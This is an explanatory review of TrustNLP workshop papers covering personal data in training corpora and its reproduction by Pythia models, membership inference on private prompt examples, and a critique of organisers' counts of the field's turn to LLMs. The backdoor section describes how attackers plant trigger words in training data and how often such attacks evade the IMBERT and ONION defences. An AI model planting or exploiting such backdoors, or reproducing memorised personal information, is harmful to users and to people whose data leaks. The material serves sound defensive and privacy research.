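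| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The two tools lead to similar totals even where their raw counts differ greatly. For international bank account numbers, the patterns produced 11 times as many detections as Presidio, but most of them were false. The credit card estimates are much less certain because they rest on five real card numbers in one sample and one in the other.

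C4 does contain social security numbers, although the team found none in its sample of 200 detections. They came across a page listing those of dead people. If 1% of Presidio's detections were real, there would be more than 23,000, and a sample of 200 could easily miss them all. The team also read the 100 documents with the most detections, of which 31% were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names and 8% were US voter lists with addresses.

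Subramani and colleagues did not check detections in the Pile but expected similar accuracy there. Later work suggests otherwise for phone numbers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) adapted their patterns and added rules to discard common errors, such as book numbers. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that almost none of the phone numbers these adapted patterns flagged in the Pile were real.

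The 2026 study also tested whether models reproduce personal information from their training data. It used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, and 483 items of such information that the researchers had confirmed by hand. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item and let it continue. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and nearly 20% of the email addresses. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The test favours an attacker, who would not usually have the exact preceding text.

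### Private examples inside prompts

Users can also expose private data by putting it in a prompt. For instance, a hospital might include patients' records as worked examples and let staff query the resulting system. Two non-archival papers address this risk, and their abstracts are on the Association for Computational Linguistics' page for the workshop.

Haonan Duan and colleagues showed that an attacker can often tell whether a particular record is in a model's prompt, because the model's predictions are much more confident for examples in the prompt. They found that the risk was greater than for fine-tuned models that performed equally well. Combining the outputs of several prompts reduced the risk.

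Ashwinee Panda and colleagues used a similar idea to obtain a formal privacy guarantee. The LLM produces one answer from each group of private examples, the system adds noise to the vote counts, and the answer with the highest noisy count wins. If a patient's record is in only one group, removing it can change at most one vote, and the noise can hide a change that small. Performance fell by less than 2% on four benchmarks. The noise protects the records from people who see the answers, but not from a company that runs the LLM and receives the prompts.

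### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as the meaningless word "mn", to some training examples and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally on text without the trigger, but gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present. A spammer could use this to get messages past a filter. Anyone who downloads a ready-made model is exposed, because they can't see how it was trained.

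*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that needs only the suspect model. It calculates how sensitive the model's prediction is to each word in a sentence and marks the three most influential words as suspicious. Deleting them removes many triggers but also damages ordinary sentences. For example, a model can't judge "a sometimes tedious film" without "tedious". On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy on clean text fell from 92% to 76%.

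The researchers therefore added a threshold. A trigger makes the model extremely confident, so small changes to the words barely affect the result. IMBERT now deletes an influential word only if the model's sensitivity to such changes is below a set level. Accuracy on clean text recovered to 91%, but more attacks succeeded. The table shows how often attacks on SST-2 succeeded, with and without a defence. ONION is an earlier method that uses GPT-2 to remove words that don't fit the sentence.

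| Trigger | No defence | ONION | IMBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words | 100% | 72.3% | 60.4% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 99.8% | 18.9% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.5% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

The abstract's claim that IMBERT finds up to 98.5% of triggers comes from a test of the meaningless-word attack on SST-2 in which the program was given the number of triggers. In practice, that number is unknown. The attack inserts one, three or five triggers, so deleting three words leaves at least two triggers when there are five. This may explain why the attack still succeeded 37% of the time before He and colleagues added the threshold. The success rate fell to 12% when the program was given the number.

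IMBERT did almost nothing against triggers based on sentence structure. He and colleagues blame the attack's rewriting software, which often spoils the meaning of the sentences. On SST-2, however, a model without a backdoor still classified 82% of the rewritten positive reviews correctly, so spoiled meaning can account for at most 18% of cases, while the attack succeeded in 94%.

Other papers in ACL's volume cover attacks that alter an input, such as Chinese or Tibetan text, to fool a model, and ways to find backdoors that developers insert as watermarks.

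### Classifiers that take written values as input

*Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that applies a standard written by the user. In most classifiers, the standard is implicit in the training labels, so users never see it.

Their test case was sexism. They wrote two opposing values for each of 19 categories, such as role stereotyping and pay gaps. For example, one value holds that men and women are equally capable in any role, and its opposite holds that some roles suit women better. Given a sentence and a value, the model must answer "sexist", "non-sexist" or "not applicable", so the same sentence can receive different labels under different values.

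No training data existed for this task, so Bang and colleagues had OPT-175B, an LLM from Meta, write examples for each value. They fine-tuned three smaller models on these examples. The best, based on BART, reached an F1 score of 74.4, compared with 33.5 for random guessing. OPT-175B itself scored only 54.8 when asked to classify directly from a few examples.

However, a model could do well here without understanding the values. All 38 were in the training data, so it could memorise which ones go with "sexist" and which with "non-sexist", and then only check whether the sentence and the value were on the same topic. A better test uses values that were not in the training data. When Bang and colleagues left three categories out of training, their three models' scores on those categories fell to between 53 and 57. These scores are still well above guessing, so the models had learned something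 general, but a user who writes a new value could expect many wrong labels.

This kind of classifier will also apply a sexist value if someone supplies one. Bang and colleagues argue that engineers should not define the values alone, but with help from society, ethicists and social scientists.

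## How far the papers turned to large language models after ChatGPT

Only five of the 28 papers in the 2023 proceedings tested GPT-3 or a later model. Yet in the organisers' study of the series, published in August 2026, Gupta and colleagues call that year "The Generative Pivot" and argue that the first popular chat models prompted research on every trust dimension at once. Their counts show a change of topics in 2023, but the turn to LLMs is clear only from 2024.

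### The organisers' counts

Gupta and colleagues sorted all 144 papers published from 2021 to 2026 under six trust dimensions. They adapted five of these from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, two sets of tests for LLMs, and added explainability because so many early papers were about it. One team member and two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, each labelled every paper from its title and abstract, following the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers (60%). For the rest, the team member reviewed the models' suggestions and chose the final labels.

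| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Papers in the volume | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |

A paper can have several labels or none, so the columns do not add up to the number of papers.

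The study reports that each model's decisions matched the human's more than 90% of the time. This sounds better than it is. Most papers lack any given label, so annotators often agree simply by leaving it off. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, 20 of the 144 papers ended up with the safety label. Two people assigning it at random at that rate would agree on about 76% of papers, but their kappa would be 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sonnet and Nova each had a kappa of 0.88 with the human on privacy, but 0.65 and 0.67 on truthfulness and only 0.53 and 0.51 on safety.

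For 2023, this makes the safety count unreliable. The human and Nova gave the label to the same three papers, and Sonnet gave it to none. The truthfulness count is more reliable. The human and Sonnet each chose six papers and Nova chose seven, though not all the same ones. The human included a survey of social media users about machine translation and left out Khatun and Brown's test of GPT-3, which both models included. Nova labelled Aiyappa and colleagues' ChatGPT paper as fairness, perhaps because its abstract mentions "fair model evaluation".

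### Small editions and large jumps

Robustness and truthfulness each went from no papers in 2022 to six in 2023. The 2022 volume had only eight papers, so its zeros are weak evidence of a change. If six robustness papers were distributed at random among the 36 papers from those two years, all six would fall in 2023 about 19% of the time. Including 2021, which also had none, lowers the figure to 5%. This suggests a real increase, but across six dimensions, one or two such jumps could still be due to chance.

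The evidence is weaker for privacy, which was the topic of one of eight papers in 2021, six of 28 in 2023, none in 2024, and one in each of the next two years. Arnold's team wrote two of the six 2023 papers.

The best-supported change across the first three editions is the drop in papers on explainability, from nine of the first 16 to two of 28. A drop that steep would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Between 2022 and 2023, fairness also fell from 38% to 21% of the volume, and safety from 25% to 11%. So the counts don't support the claim that ChatGPT's release "activated all trust dimensions simultaneously".

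A volume with three and a half times as many papers will usually cover more topics, whatever the reason for its growth. Interest in ChatGPT may have contributed to that growth, but 2023 was also the workshop's first year at the main ACL conference, after two years at NAACL. When the workshop returned to NAACL in 2024, the proceedings shrank to 21 papers, although interest in LLMs was still rising. Location can't fully explain the changes in size either, since the 2025 edition, also at NAACL, had 38 papers.

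### Which models the papers tested

A stricter test is to count the papers whose main experiments examine the behaviour or output of GPT-3 or a later LLM. Five of the 28 (18%) qualify:

- Aiyappa and colleagues, on data contamination in ChatGPT;
- Mosca and colleagues, on detecting scientific papers written by ChatGPT and other models;
- Khatun and Brown, on how GPT-3's answers change with the prompt;
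- Lee and colleagues, on the style of GPT-3's untruthful answers;
- Portillo Wightman and colleagues, on agreement between prompts as a measure of confidence.

The first two are the only papers in ACL's volume whose abstracts name ChatGPT. Each of the five is about whether a model's output is true, whether its test scores are meaningful, or whether a person wrote the text.

Three more papers used an LLM as a tool. In one, Bang and colleagues used OPT-175B to write training examples for a smaller classifier. They also tested OPT-175B itself as a baseline, so a looser rule would give six papers instead of five. Another, *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023), used test sentences written by GPT-3, but the 24 models it tested were all of the GPT-2 generation or earlier.

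The third paper, *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023), studies pseudonymization, which replaces the names in a text with realistic substitutes. It uses GPT-3 to find the names of people, places and organisations and ChatGPT to replace them. Its abstract mentions only "Large Language Models" and names neither model, so a count based on abstracts could miss other papers like it.

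Two more papers concern LLMs but don't test one. Subramani and colleagues search for personal information in training data, and Shotaro Ishihara surveys ways to extract training data from models. Including these, only ten of the 28 papers have much to do with LLMs. A paper by Evan Lucas and Timothy Havens has "GPTs" in its title, but their attack needs access to a model's weights, and OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private.

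The papers outside the proceedings were similar. Judging by the abstracts on the Association for Computational Linguistics' workshop page, four of the 16 (25%) studied LLMs. Two dealt with private examples in prompts. The third tested GPT-3 on questions with no definite answer, and the fourth examined whether Google's PaLM relies on the text it is given when that text contradicts what it learned in training.

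Researchers had practical reasons to keep using smaller models. Aiyappa and colleagues had to type tweets into ChatGPT by hand, and Yermilov and colleagues tried only a few prompts because each request cost money. Methods such as He and colleagues' backdoor defence require access to the model's internals, which OpenAI's customers did not have.

The LLM was not always better. In Yermilov and colleagues' test, it left 36% of names unchanged, while the best older tool, which had the advantage of training on the same dataset, left 10%. The LLM's rewritten texts were the hardest to tell from real ones, but using it meant sending private text to an outside company. The researchers acknowledge that this can defeat the purpose of protecting privacy.

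### Classifiers and generated text

None of the volume's six papers on social bias audited what generative models produce, although Gupta and colleagues write that fairness research moved in 2023 from measuring embeddings to "auditing generative outputs". Yee, Venkit and Jourdan, each with colleagues, tested systems that label or score text. Shijing Chen and colleagues studied recurrent networks, a design older than BERT.

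The remaining two are the closest to the study's description because both include GPT-2, which can write text, though neither used it to do so. Hosseini and colleagues measured the probability each of their models assigned to 6,541 ready-made sentences about 13 groups, some harmful and some harmless. The 2022 volume already had a paper on bias measures of this kind. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, added a layer to GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa that picks one of three answers to a question. They then compared the answers picked when the question used one of the 200 most common first names in US records with those picked when it used one of the 200 rarest.

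One fairness paper at the workshop, by Karen Zhou and Chenhao Tan, did audit generated text. It compared how automatic summaries of news articles portray Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The paper was in the non-archival track, which the study leaves out.

The six robustness papers are also mostly about older systems. Four attack or defend fine-tuned models that mainly classify text. One of these, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023), asks which film reviews and tweets an attacker could most easily alter to fool a classifier, using four models of 110 million parameters each. The other two are Ishihara's survey and Lucas and Havens's paper, which uses a model that writes summaries. None of the six is about jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chat assistant into breaking its rules. Papers on jailbreaks first appear in the 2024 volume.

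### Too little time

Authors had less than five months between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the paper deadline. The Association for Computational Linguistics suggested that workshops issue their first call for papers on 10 January, about six weeks after the release.

Some of the 2023 papers were finished, or nearly finished, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. Bang and colleagues were already building on LLMs when they posted theirs in October 2022. Yee and colleagues' audit also appeared in 2022, and Hosseini and colleagues' study of 24 models followed in January 2023. Later preprint dates are less informative. Jeoung, Raina and Yermilov each posted a paper with colleagues in June 2023, after the workshop had chosen its papers, and could have started the work at any time before that.

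Only three of the 28 papers clearly depended on ChatGPT's release. The papers by Aiyappa and Mosca study ChatGPT, and Yermilov's uses it. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so researchers could have planned the other papers on large language models without ChatGPT.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that research follows each new capability after "a stable multi-month research lag", though they concede that they identified the pattern in hindsight. A meeting held once a year is too infrequent for measuring a delay in months.

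### Joining the topics

Ishihara's survey (robustness and privacy) and the machine translation survey (safety and truthfulness) are the two papers from 2023 labeled with more than one trust goal. That count depends on the annotator, as Sonnet gave more than one label to three of the 28 papers and Nova to six.

One example is a paper by Dongfang Li and colleagues, who made a text classifier more robust in order to get more faithful explanations from it. The title mentions both aims. Both AI models labeled the paper as robustness and explainability, but the human's final label was explainability alone.

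By the human's labels, the share of joint work rose and fell over the series. Two of eight papers had two labels in 2022, two of 28 in 2023, four of 21 in 2024 and one of 38 in 2025. In 2026 about a quarter had two, often because they used explainability methods to study truthfulness.

### When the shift became clear

Titles give a crude measure of the shift. In the study's list of papers, none of the 16 titles from 2021 and 2022 mentions LLMs, ChatGPT, GPT-3 or GPT-4. Four of 28 do in 2023 (14%), eight of 21 in 2024 (38%), 15 of 38 in 2025 (39%) and 20 of 41 in 2026 (49%). The share rose most in 2024, the first edition whose authors had more than a year to work with ChatGPT. The measure misses papers such as Lee and colleagues', which tests GPT-3 without naming it in the title.

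The fourth workshop met in Mexico City on 21 June 2024. The organisers' introduction to the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (Chang, Ovalle and colleagues, 2024) opens with the growth of LLMs and mentions Claude 2.0, ChatGPT and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Papers at the workshop described a jailbreak that mixes several languages in one prompt and a method of training LLMs to refuse malicious documents.

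By 2025 the organisers were asking for LLM research directly. Eight of the 11 topics in that year's call for papers, *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, mention LLMs. The share of papers on truthfulness was 21% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 37% (14 of 38) in 2025. One of those 14, by Zhengyan Shi and colleagues, uses disagreement between an LLM's answers to detect ambiguous questions, an idea close to Portillo Wightman's.

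Gupta and colleagues give a combined figure of 37% for 2025 and 2026 in their text, but 34% in their table. In one passage they also count 11 explainability papers and eight safety papers for 2026, while the table lists 13 and nine.

By the table's count, explainability rose from two of 38 papers in 2025 to 13 of 41 in 2026. Early papers on the subject mostly examined which words had led a classifier to its decision. Many of the new ones examine and alter the internals of LLMs. Zacharie Bugaud, for instance, found that altering the activity of a single layer easily corrupts a model's recall of facts but rarely repairs it.

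TrustNLP's call for its 2026 edition, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*, names LLMs in only two of its 13 topics. The organisers probably stopped naming them in most topics because most submissions would be about LLMs anyway. The introduction instead highlights agentic models, which carry out tasks such as coding and browsing the web.

It is still unknown whether the workshop turned to large language models before or after the rest of the field. Gupta and colleagues compared its topics with those of 2,169 trust-related papers from four larger NLP conferences and found a similar mix. But they combined all the years from 2021 to 2026, so their comparison can't show which changed first.
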